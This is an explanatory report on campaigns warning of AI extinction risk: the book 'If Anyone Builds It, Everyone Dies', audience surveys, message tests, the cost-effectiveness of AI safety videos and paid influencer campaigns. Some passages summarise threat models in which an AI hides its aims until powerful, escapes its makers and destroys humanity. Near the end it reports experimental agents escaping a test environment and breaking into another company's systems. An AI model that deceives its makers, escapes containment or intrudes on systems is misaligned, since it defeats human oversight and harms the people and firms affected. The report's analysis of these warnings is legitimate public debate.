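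*AI 2027* presents the race as a disaster, and even its happier ending depends on luck. Kokotajlo and his co-authors tried to write an ending in which humanity had more time to make AI safe, but could not find a version of international politics that seemed realistic enough. Readers could conclude that countries need to cooperate before a crisis, or that cooperation is hopeless. In 2026 the authors published *AI 2040*, a scenario with their recommendations, including ways for countries to coordinate.

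The United States was competing with China over AI before either text appeared, and had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. When Douthat asked whether America could pause if AI began to get out of control, Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The committee in *AI 2027* faces the same dilemma, and when it decides to race, almost everyone dies. Vance may have taken the worry about China from the scenario, but two months before it appeared he had told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

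## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, and tests of which messages persuade

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that any superintelligence made with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth, whichever company or country made it. *AI 2027*, by contrast, has one ending in which humans stay in control. Some campaigners who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fear think the book's message puts people off, and both sides have tried to test how the public responds.

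### From research to a public campaign

MIRI began in 2000 aiming to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He soon changed his mind, and from about 2003 MIRI looked for ways to make such a machine safe. In 2020 Soares judged that its latest research programme, then three years old, had largely failed. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, explains in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the staff had lost hope of anyone finding a technical solution in time, while the public was more receptive than they had expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 article for Time was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that year, the majority leader opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

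One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote to Bourgon's post. She thought MIRI was better at research than at campaigning. She also expected technical evidence aimed at government scientists and AI companies to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

MIRI (2024) then published a communications strategy for convincing the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Politicians usually compromise, and MIRI expected a compromise here to be useless. It thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative was the death of everyone, including their own children. Voters mattered because elected politicians want to please them. The plans included a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference to answer their objections.

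Several people had advised MIRI's staff to be more diplomatic. The staff replied that plenty of organisations already took a moderate line, and that many people at those organisations privately agreed with MIRI. They also believed that audiences notice when someone is trying to manage their reactions, and that nobody would support a measure as drastic as a worldwide shutdown after hearing a mild account of the danger. They accepted that some people would stop inviting them to meetings.

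### What the book asks for

The book is about 60,000 words long, and Soares's *Eliezer and I wrote a book* described it as a big push to bring the subject into the mainstream. Its central claim is that companies grow AI systems rather than design them. Engineers adjust a system automatically until its outputs score well, without writing down what it should want, and nobody can read its goals from the result. The authors compare this to evolution, which favoured people who had many children but gave them desires for sex, food and status, so that people now use contraception. A system trained to be helpful might similarly end up with quite different aims and, as Bostrom had also warned, hide them until it was powerful enough to pursue them. Few of its possible aims would leave humans alive.

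The second part tells the story of an AI called Sable, which escapes from its makers and eventually destroys humanity. In the third part, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty. Inspectors would monitor every large collection of AI chips, and governments would ban research that made it possible to train powerful systems with fewer chips. If a country outside the treaty built a dangerous data centre, treaty members would be ready to bomb it, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the ban to last for decades. For now, they ask politicians to say openly that their country would stop if the others did.

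### Sales, coverage, donations and politicians

MIRI is the source of most of the evidence about what the book achieved.

| Outcome | Evidence | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sales rank | 7th in combined print and e-book nonfiction, 8th in hardcover nonfiction | New York Times |
| Reviews | The Guardian, The Times, Bloomberg and others | The publications |
| Audience for interviews | "Millions" of views | MIRI |
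| Donations | $3.4 million from a fundraiser, then $12.9 million from two donors | MIRI |
| Influence on Congress | Unnamed members said the book had affected their thinking | MIRI |

The two ranks appear in *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong discussion that abbreviates the book's title. One reader asked what the ranking meant, since the book had few reviews on Amazon. A rank compares a book with its competitors and doesn't give the number of copies sold. For a rough idea of the sales needed, the publisher had told Soares that 10,000 advance orders would give the book a good chance of reaching the list. Advance orders count towards first-week sales, and Soares had asked LessWrong's readers to place theirs four months ahead, so some of the sales behind the rank came from people who already agreed with him.

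The book received broad press coverage. In its December newsletter, MIRI (2025) listed CNN, ABC, NPR and CBS among the broadcasters that had interviewed its authors. In an appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) said that some journalists called the book a must-read while others dismissed it. MIRI also paid for advertising. The *Media Kit* for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes artwork for a San Francisco billboard and for advertisements on the news site Semafor. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

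The book's endorsers were unusually varied and included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. Shanahan wrote that he was sceptical that AI was heading towards human extinction, but that its proposals deserved serious consideration. Like the signatures on the 2015 open letter, the endorsements don't show that every endorser agreed with the main claim. One commenter on *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thought it normal to ignore the praise on a book's cover. Another accepted that the praise was almost no evidence of whether the book was right, but pointed out that other AI safety projects had tried and failed to get such prominent endorsers. On this view, the endorsements are evidence that prominent people now feel able to discuss extinction in public.

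MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave $1.8 million in December 2025 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. The total fell well short of the $6 million target but was the largest in MIRI's history. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million to close the gap, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, 20 times Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI in 2016.

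MIRI doesn't say that the book prompted any of these gifts. New donors gave 38% of the money from individuals, or about $685,000, so the book can't have brought in more than that from newcomers during the fundraiser. It may have brought in much less, because MIRI had not held a fundraiser since 2019 and the promise to double people's gifts gave them another reason to donate. Moskovitz's reasons for the $10 million gift are not public, so the book may have raised more through that gift than through all the smaller ones together, or it may have played no part in it.

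The evidence of political influence is weaker still. MIRI says that various members of Congress told it the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, and that it remains to be seen how much of this will lead to action. It doesn't name the members, so nobody else can ask them what changed, whereas Vice President Vance spoke publicly about reading what seems to have been *AI 2027*. Bourgon gave evidence to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in November 2025, but he might have been invited even without the book, since MIRI's governance researchers had advised officials before it came out.

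### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, directly measured changes in attendees' views. Soares spoke about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026 for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after.

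For the main question, respondents estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges. To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares replaced each answer with the midpoint of its range: 2.5%, 12.5%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 87.5% or 97.5%.

Suppose three people choose 20–40%, 40–60% and 60–80%. The mean of the midpoints is (30 + 50 + 70) ÷ 3 = 50%. If the second person moves up to 60–80%, the mean becomes 56.7%. Her estimate may have gone from 59% to 61%, or from 41% to 79%, but either counts as a rise of 20 points. A rise from 41% to 59% would not change the mean.

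The actual mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The midpoints of neighbouring ranges are 10 to 20 points apart, so if everyone who moved had moved by only one range, the mean could have risen by at most 5.8 points, which means at least one person moved further. Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but this 20-point rise means only that the middle respondent now fell in the next range. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%.

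The size of the change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table omits the one respondent who had heard nothing.

| Earlier familiarity | Respondents | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

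Chance is a poor explanation for the overall rise. If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, a split as uneven as 29 to six would be very rare. Kestin and Soares calculate that this split would be 3,734 times as likely if each person had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up. This shows that something pushed the answers upwards, but not whether the arguments did.

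News is unlikely to have changed many minds in just over an hour. But people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer he hopes for, even anonymously, though those who already know the subject well may be less likely to. A comparison group that heard a talk against the book's argument would have helped test this. If that group's estimates fell by as much as this group's rose, the study would mainly show that audiences move towards the speaker's view. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that their beliefs really changed. But a persuasive speaker could have produced both changes even if his arguments were bad.

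The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll in 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who found the title absurd probably did not attend. Another 40 people completed the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left because they disliked what they heard.

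Nobody followed up with the respondents, so the survey can't show how long the change lasted. Respondents also rated their earlier familiarity after the event, when having just learned a lot may have led them to underrate what they had known. The contrast with the experts depends on ten people, eight of whom didn't change their answers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. They also disclose that Soares works for MIRI, but he was still testing his own talk about his own book, and speakers have little reason to publish surveys showing that their talks had no effect.

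### Eighteen messages and 1,063 people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction are a poor way to start a public movement, because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They give the book's title as one example of a message that is likely to attract attention but then be rejected. They acknowledge that these explanations come from research on other subjects and that nobody has tested them directly on messages about AI.

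Their own test compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, to find which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. A message that people picked as most and least compelling equally often scored around zero. This method makes people choose between dangers, unlike Hoes and Gilardi's ratings.

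Of the six themes, jobs scored highest and children also scored well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the summary's claim that it was the weakest theme "across all demographics" is too strong.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than how the theme is presented. But with only three messages per theme, one badly written sentence can change the result. They found that one message about an AI therapist had lowered the score for the mental health theme, which was about zero without it. A weak sentence could have lowered the score for existential risk too, although the theme's other two messages would also have had to do poorly for it to come last.

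The scores also show only which messages respondents said were more compelling than others, so the lowest-scoring message might still persuade many people and the highest-scoring one might lead nobody to act. Inaction is a particular risk with the winning theme, jobs, because people in the researchers' focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

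Internet search behaviour gives some support to the claim that people respond to a harm they can imagine in their own family. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even around the 2023 statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. But a search doesn't show what the person wanted, and the lawsuit by the teenager's family gave people a specific reason to read about regulation.

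These researchers are also campaigners, so they have an interest in finding that the public will respond to the right campaign. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* lists three organisations behind the work: the Centre, which is a think tank; the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI; and Blue State, a campaign agency. But the researchers say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last.

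### Blunt or moderate

Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book before its release, describes himself as a moderate who puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%. While evaluating grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of organisations with better connections, and it answered "moral clarity". Moderates believe that caution keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI believes the public is tired of careful wording. Alexander noticed that each side honestly holds its position and also happens to think its own message is better publicity.

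He recommended the book as an introduction for ordinary readers, but criticised how it tries to persuade them. He objected that the story of Sable depends on an invented technique that makes the AI suddenly more capable, and that each of its many twists gives readers another chance to stop believing it. He thought the passage about bombing data centres would help hostile critics, although he considered the idea fairly normal for arms control. He also wanted to know how the authors would get governments to agree to a treaty. Even so, he was reluctant to call the plan hopeless, because he had once doubted that writing a Harry Potter story was a sensible use of Yudkowsky's time, and he still meets students who came to AI safety through it.

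Clara Collier, reviewing the book for Asterisk magazine, attacked the argument itself. She argued that Yudkowsky formed his views when he expected people to write advanced AI by hand and doubted that neural networks would get far. He has kept the same conclusions, she said, even though the technology has changed completely. Today's systems learn from human writing, which she thought might give them something like human values. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on the type of AI. Very few of the possible systems powerful enough to transform the world would care about people, the employee said, and finding one is even harder when nobody understands how the system works. The reply explains how Yudkowsky could be wrong about neural networks and still be right about the danger. But it doesn't rule out that training on human writing makes a caring system more likely,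 and the book's near-certainty depends on ruling that out.

Collier's objection also matters for tactics. Kestin raised a version of it with Soares at Harvard, and suggests that it may be why two of the experts lowered their estimates. A speaker who says catastrophe is almost certain has to rebut the objection, while one who says only that it is possible can concede the point and still make their case.

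A commenter on Bourgon's post worried that if MIRI tells everyone that controlling AI is extremely hard, and companies then appear to make progress, MIRI could lose too much credibility to warn about anything else. Others replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong.

Soares thinks the speaker's manner matters as much as the claim. He argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners notice embarrassment, and take the danger more seriously when the speaker treats it as obvious and serious. Neither the Harvard survey nor the message test can confirm this, because nobody at Harvard heard a more hesitant version of the talk and the message test mainly compared topics. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a blunt or a hesitant version of the same warning, then check months later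 who had written to a politician.

Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction made randomly chosen readers rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, so people don't automatically reject reminders of death. But the message test makes it unlikely that hearing the plain truth about extinction is enough to make the public treat it as a priority. The two results are compatible, because a person can come to believe in a danger and still care more about her job.

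Much of the remaining disagreement is about the campaign's goal. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about children and jobs will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against larger dangers, but they warn that it could lead only to age limits for chatbots. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, which testing and audits alone would not deliver. If MIRI is right that nothing less will work, a petition about chatbots could attract ten times as many signatures as one about extinction and still achieve very little. But if careful testing can make advanced AI reasonably safe, campaigners who insist on a halt may be turning away people who would have supported testing.

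## Videos and podcasts, and the price of attention

Nate Soares spoke to about 180 people at Harvard, while a single YouTube video retelling *AI 2027* has had more than ten million views. YouTube records how long people watch, so donors can work out how much they spend per hour of viewing, but they know much less about what viewers do afterwards.

### The main channels

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which he believed was the first public comparison of what such channels achieve with what they cost. He distributes grants through Manifund, and Austin Chen, who worked on the study with him, helps run it. Manifund pays for videos like the ones they compared, so they had an interest in showing that video works, but also in finding out which videos wasted money.

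| Channel | Content | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles | Explains technical problems to camera | His own, then about $300,000 in grants |
| Rational Animations | Animated explainers | About $4.4 million, mostly grants, including $2.8 million from Open Philanthropy |
| AI Species | Drew Spartz's narrated documentaries | About $100,000 in spending and a year of his time; earns advertising income |
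| AI in Context | Cinematic stories presented by Aric Floyd | 80,000 Hours |
| Cognitive Revolution | Nathan Labenz's technical interviews | About $500,000 in revenue over two years, largely from sponsors |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Long interviews with AI researchers and company heads | Sponsors |

Their audiences differ a lot. Many of Miles's viewers found him through Computerphile, a computer science channel popular with technically minded young people. Patel's audience is smaller than some of the others but includes billionaires and heads of state, according to Chen, and trading firms pay a lot to advertise to it. Abramovitch left Patel out of the ranking because few of his episodes are about AI safety and nobody had named him when asked for AI safety YouTubers. Chen disagreed, arguing that Patel may reach more of the people who make important decisions than all the other channels.

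### From views to quality-adjusted minutes

Abramovitch first estimated how many minutes people had watched. He wrote a program to collect each video's views and length, multiplied views by length, and assumed the average viewer watched 33% of a video. Creators who replied supplied their real figures. He had guessed 50% for AI Species until Spartz told him 30–35% was more realistic.

To calculate costs, he added spending and the value of unpaid work, then subtracted any revenue from advertisers and sponsors. Subtracting revenue tripled Cognitive Revolution's score, because it had cost about $750,000 and earned $500,000, leaving a net cost of $250,000. If it had earned $750,000, its net cost would have been zero and its score meaningless.

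He then multiplied the minutes by three weights:

- Audience quality (Qa) is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, and higher for viewers with more talent, money or influence. Most audiences should score between 1 and 10, but one consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
- Fidelity (Qf) measures how well a minute conveys something important, compared with an average minute of Miles's videos. If you would give up four minutes of a video for one of his, it scores 0.25.
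- Alignment of message (Qm) runs from −1 to 1, depending on how close the message is to the one you most want viewers to hear.

The full formula is:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The score is the number of quality-adjusted minutes divided by the cost, and Abramovitch estimated that good channels produced 150–300 per dollar. By comparison, a dollar would pay someone on the world's average income to watch for ten minutes, or buy about eight minutes of promotion on YouTube. Mox, a San Francisco workspace, cited an unweighted figure of about 120 minutes per dollar when it advertised a fellowship for video creators as an opportunity for "attention arbitrage".

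A reader of the forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, applied the method to *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about superintelligence, which had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, total viewing time was 507,000 × 27 × ⅓ ≈ 4.56 million minutes. The film had won a $20,000 prize. If that covered the full cost, including Shepherd's time, the film got about 228 minutes of viewing per dollar, but the reader didn't know whether the prize covered everything. If the film cost $40,000, the figure falls to 114.

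The same film with the same viewers can get very different scores, depending on the values we choose. If we give it an audience quality of 4, a fidelity of 0.5 and an alignment of 1, its score is 228 × 4 × 0.5 × 1, or about 456. If we raise only the audience quality to 12, which is what Abramovitch gave Miles, the score is about 1,370. Someone who wanted AI to develop as fast as possible might keep the original audience quality and fidelity but set the alignment to −1, which would make the score about −456.

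### How the weights changed the ranking

To set his weights, Abramovitch watched many of the videos and asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him, so Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and Rational Animations' audience a weight of 4. He acknowledged that his sample favoured people in San Francisco with an interest in AI safety, since he had approached about 46 of the 50 at Mox and a local social evening. Such people are more likely to know the longest-established channel.

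The weights changed some channels' results substantially. On Abramovitch's original figures, Miles had produced 31.6 million minutes for about $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. A weight of 12 raises that to about 380. Rational Animations came eighth both before and after weighting, because it had spent so much. AI Species and Cognitive Revolution were among the leaders after weighting.

Michael Dickens, a commenter, ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. The last column is calculated from the combined scores he published and the unweighted minutes in the original study.

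| Channel | Views per dollar | Rank by views | Rank by minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 1 | 9 or 10 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Species | 35 | 3 or 4 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 5 | 3 |
| AI Risk Network | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 7 or 8 | 7 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 7 or 8 | 6 |
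| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 10 | 9 or 10 |

Trazzi's clips therefore ranked first by views but close to last by minutes watched. Part of that gap came from an error in the study. Trazzi pointed out that people had watched his clips for 4.15 million minutes, about ten times the study's estimate, which raised their unweighted score from 18 to about 160 per dollar. He also noticed that Abramovitch had counted all 17 million views on the Future of Life Institute's channel, although its podcast had only about a million. Miles found that the study's figures for him left out his Computerphile videos, which added an estimated 97 million minutes. He had also received about $300,000 in grants, not $1 million, but Chen replied that the larger figure was meant to include his unpaid time.

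Trazzi objected to the weights too. Abramovitch had given The Inside View a total of 0.2, a sixtieth of Miles's 12, although its second most popular video was an interview with Miles. Trazzi's own estimate was 2.7. He first gave his TikTok clips a total of 2, then halved it after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through a feed take in much of what they see. Abramovitch replied that most creators preferred whichever method gave them better numbers. He had always described the weights as subjective and had published the spreadsheet so that anyone could substitute their own. Donors can use it to see what they disagree about, but not to work out whose weights are right.

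The ranking is also a poor guide to what new money would achieve. It shows the average result of past spending, and it leaves out people who started a channel, failed to find an audience and gave up. A donor who backs beginners also pays for the ones who fail.

### Minutes and actions

Dickens's main objection was that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters much less than the first. Abramovitch asked when Dickens had ever acted because of a video of a minute or less. Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes fell only slightly, and said he would choose five or six million people watching for an hour over 100 million watching for two minutes. If every minute were equally valuable, 3.3 million people watching for an hour would match the 100 million, so his preference implies a discount that his formula omits.

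Spartz cited advertising prices as some evidence. Advertisers pay about $3–10 per thousand views of a long video and a tenth to a hundredth as much for short ones, and they have a strong incentive to find out which audiences respond. But they are paying for sales, and viewers who would buy a new product might never consider changing careers.

Another commenter compared viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. Trazzi's example was Siliconversations, a small channel that wasn't in the ranking. In May 2025 it released a video showing viewers how to use a tool from the campaign group ControlAI to email their representatives about AI in 17 seconds. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most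 80,000 views, or at least one per 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had 1.4 million views and, Trazzi believed, produced many fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been one per 700 views.

This is unusually direct evidence that a video made people act, since few of them would have found the tool that week on their own. It doesn't show that the emails changed any legislator's mind. Trazzi also admitted that his measure would undervalue videos that start someone on a career change lasting years. He suggested adding weights for originality and for how neglected a type of video is, but these would add more personal judgement to a formula critics already considered too subjective.

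Some campaigners measure changes in belief. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles in newspapers and magazines, reported that its surveys found a lasting change of mind in 22% of people who saw its material. From that he estimated that 1.8 million people had changed their minds. The 22% is a better measure of persuasion than minutes, but the 1.8 million depends on circulation figures, which he thought might overstate how many people read the articles.

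80,000 Hours has published the most detailed figures for a single channel. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) covers the AI 2027 video and a second one about xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme, had expected the first to get 15,000–50,000 views.

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
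| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |

The same team spent slightly more on the second video and got about a quarter as many minutes per dollar, so one success is weak evidence of what the next grant will buy. Messinger attributed part of the first video's success to its subject, since other channels' videos about *AI 2027* had also done unusually well. A newsletter with 500,000 subscribers also helped the first video.

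Each hour people spent watching the first video cost about 11 cents. Messinger thought an hour of watching might be worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, because viewers are less attentive and less likely to be suited to the careers it recommends. The equivalent of an hour's reading would then cost between 33 cents and $33. She considered even $33 reasonable compared with the organisation's other programmes. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' review of its recent work calculated that it had spent $18 for every hour people engaged with its content in 2024, so on Messinger's most pessimistic assumption the video would be less cost-effective than average.

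What viewers learn also affects the value of an hour of viewing. One commenter on the forum copy of the retrospective complained that the AI 2027 video left out important caveats, especially how much the forecast depended on its authors' intuitions. A video can hold people's attention for longer partly because it leaves out such caveats, and the formula counts every extra minute in its favor.

Messinger wrote that her team lacked good data on who was watching or whether viewers changed their behaviour, and wasn't sure what it wanted them to do. In January 2026 she told a reader that the team still didn't know how much impact it was having. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reported three million views for the second video and about 181 new placements that the organisation attributed to its job board. It didn't report how many viewers had applied for a job, donated or contacted a legislator.

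### Research years as a unit

An alternative is to measure the research that follows. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) introduced the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Research on adversarial robustness tries to stop people from fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs. The measure gives more weight to work by professors and less to work far in the future. A programme's effect is the difference between the research people would do with it and without it.

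In the Center's simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers, each with 60 working years ahead and a 1% chance of moving from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness because of the programme. Each researcher therefore contributes an average of 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 research years. The total is 60 research years, or 600 per $1 million.

The Center then estimated results for real activities at the NeurIPS conference and for simply paying a researcher.

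| Activity | Cost | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Social event | $5,200 | 29,000 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 3,300 |
| Competition to detect hidden flaws in models | $65,000 | 390 |
| Funding a scientist for a year | $500,000 | 170 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 35 |

The social event's huge score depends on the assumption that people who stayed for more than five minutes would change their research very slightly for the rest of their careers. As the Center added each factor to the model, the estimate also went from 34,000 to 77,000, then to 394,000, and finally to 29,000. The Center described most of its assumptions as first guesses and didn't want anyone to treat the results as final.

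Research years are closer than viewer-minutes to what AI safety donors want, and the calculation accounts for what would have happened anyway, but the important numbers are harder to observe. Suppose a video costing $126,000, Abramovitch's figure for the AI 2027 video, led one viewer to do ten quality-adjusted years of research that nobody would otherwise have done. The video would score about 79 quality-adjusted years per $1 million, better than funding the PhD student and worse than funding the scientist. Two such viewers would put it roughly level with the scientist. Nobody knows whether the real number is zero, two or fifty.

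### Paid creators on both sides

Donors have also begun to train new creators. Chen co-founded the Frame Fellowship, which brought 11 of them to San Francisco from January to March 2026. According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, they produced more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated seven million views in eight weeks. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows received funding or contracts from organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and BlueDot. The organisers published these figures, which are their own, while raising money for a second group.

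The AI industry's supporters have a larger fund, Leading the Future. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The Texas Tribune (2026) lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, among the PAC's backers. One of its offshoots ran ads that promoted a Texas congressional candidate as a "Trump conservative" and didn't mention AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the launch of another offshoot, Build American AI, to campaign for federal regulation in place of state laws.

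In April 2026 Wired reported that Build American AI was behind a campaign in which a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to describe Chinese AI as a threat to American jobs and families' personal data. *The Influence Machine*, a commentary on the report, adds that the agency wanted creators with left-leaning audiences, and that Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments. OpenAI and Palantir denied funding either group, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian account of Wired's findings. One influencer with 1.4 million followers had labelled her post as an advertisement without saying who paid for it, but the post named Build American AI by the time The Insider looked.

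The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI companies to be safer and more open, investigated similar posts on X. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concludes that more than 80 influencers were "likely" paid to promote pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most posts carried no disclosure, so the investigators relied partly on links that led back to an influencer marketing company. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* presents the payments as fact but acknowledges that nothing conclusively connects the campaigns to Nvidia.

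The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that no US federal rule requires people to disclose payments for political support on social media, and that only a few states require it.

Critics make the same accusation about warnings of AI risk. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026), an essay on a Chinese business news site, argues that both sides buy emotion that looks spontaneous. It describes an $8 million campaign by the Future of Life Institute that included advertisements in which a mother talks about her child's suicide. A public relations firm working on the campaign's creator programme looked for builders, teachers, parents and veterans. The essay also recounts a claim by the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder that a lobbying group offered her a large fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. She said the group had already written the script, including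 how frightened she should look, and would not reveal who was paying. She refused the offer but didn't identify the group, so nobody can check who was behind it or how common such offers are.

People paid to warn about AI can still be sincere. Miles made his early videos with his own money, and Frame's other co-founder gave up a six-figure consulting job after reading *AI 2027*. But hidden payments, like the undisclosed connections Ahmed complained about, can make opinions look more independent than they are. If one campaign hired seven of the ten creators a viewer sees warning about AI, the viewer has heard at most four independent opinions.

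Most American voters in the 2023 poll were already concerned, so these campaigns did not create all of the public's concern. The biggest videos also show signs of real interest. About 4% of views of the AI 2027 video led to a like. By contrast, Trazzi suspected that some AI safety podcasts had bought many of their views through advertising, because a video with 20,000 views and only 50 likes has a like rate of 0.25%, far below normal. A low like rate can expose bought views, but a video in which the creator reads a sponsor's script could easily have a normal one.

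Several AI safety creators told Abramovitch how much they had spent and who had paid for it. He published the details in Manifund's newsletter and on the effective altruism forum, where few of the channels' viewers would think to look.

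## Jacob Coxon's resignation post and the response of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher with a new account on X, announced in a thread of seven short posts that he had left Anthropic. Within days the thread had more than ten times as many views as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027* video, which had 8.9 million by December 2025. A view on X can be a glance while scrolling, so the two figures measure different things. But politicians, company heads and two governments responded to the thread within a week or so. Pollsters had been asking Americans about AI before he posted.

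### From the July letter to the White House accord

In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* puts the number at 1,300 and names Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI as two nonprofits that helped organise the letter.

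Coxon posted his thread on the evening of 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translated the thread for Turkish readers, includes the parts that most headlines left out. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger, and that people at Anthropic understood it but thought they had to get there first because nobody else would behave responsibly. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but said that preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking researchers at the companies to use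 the moment to demand different conditions.

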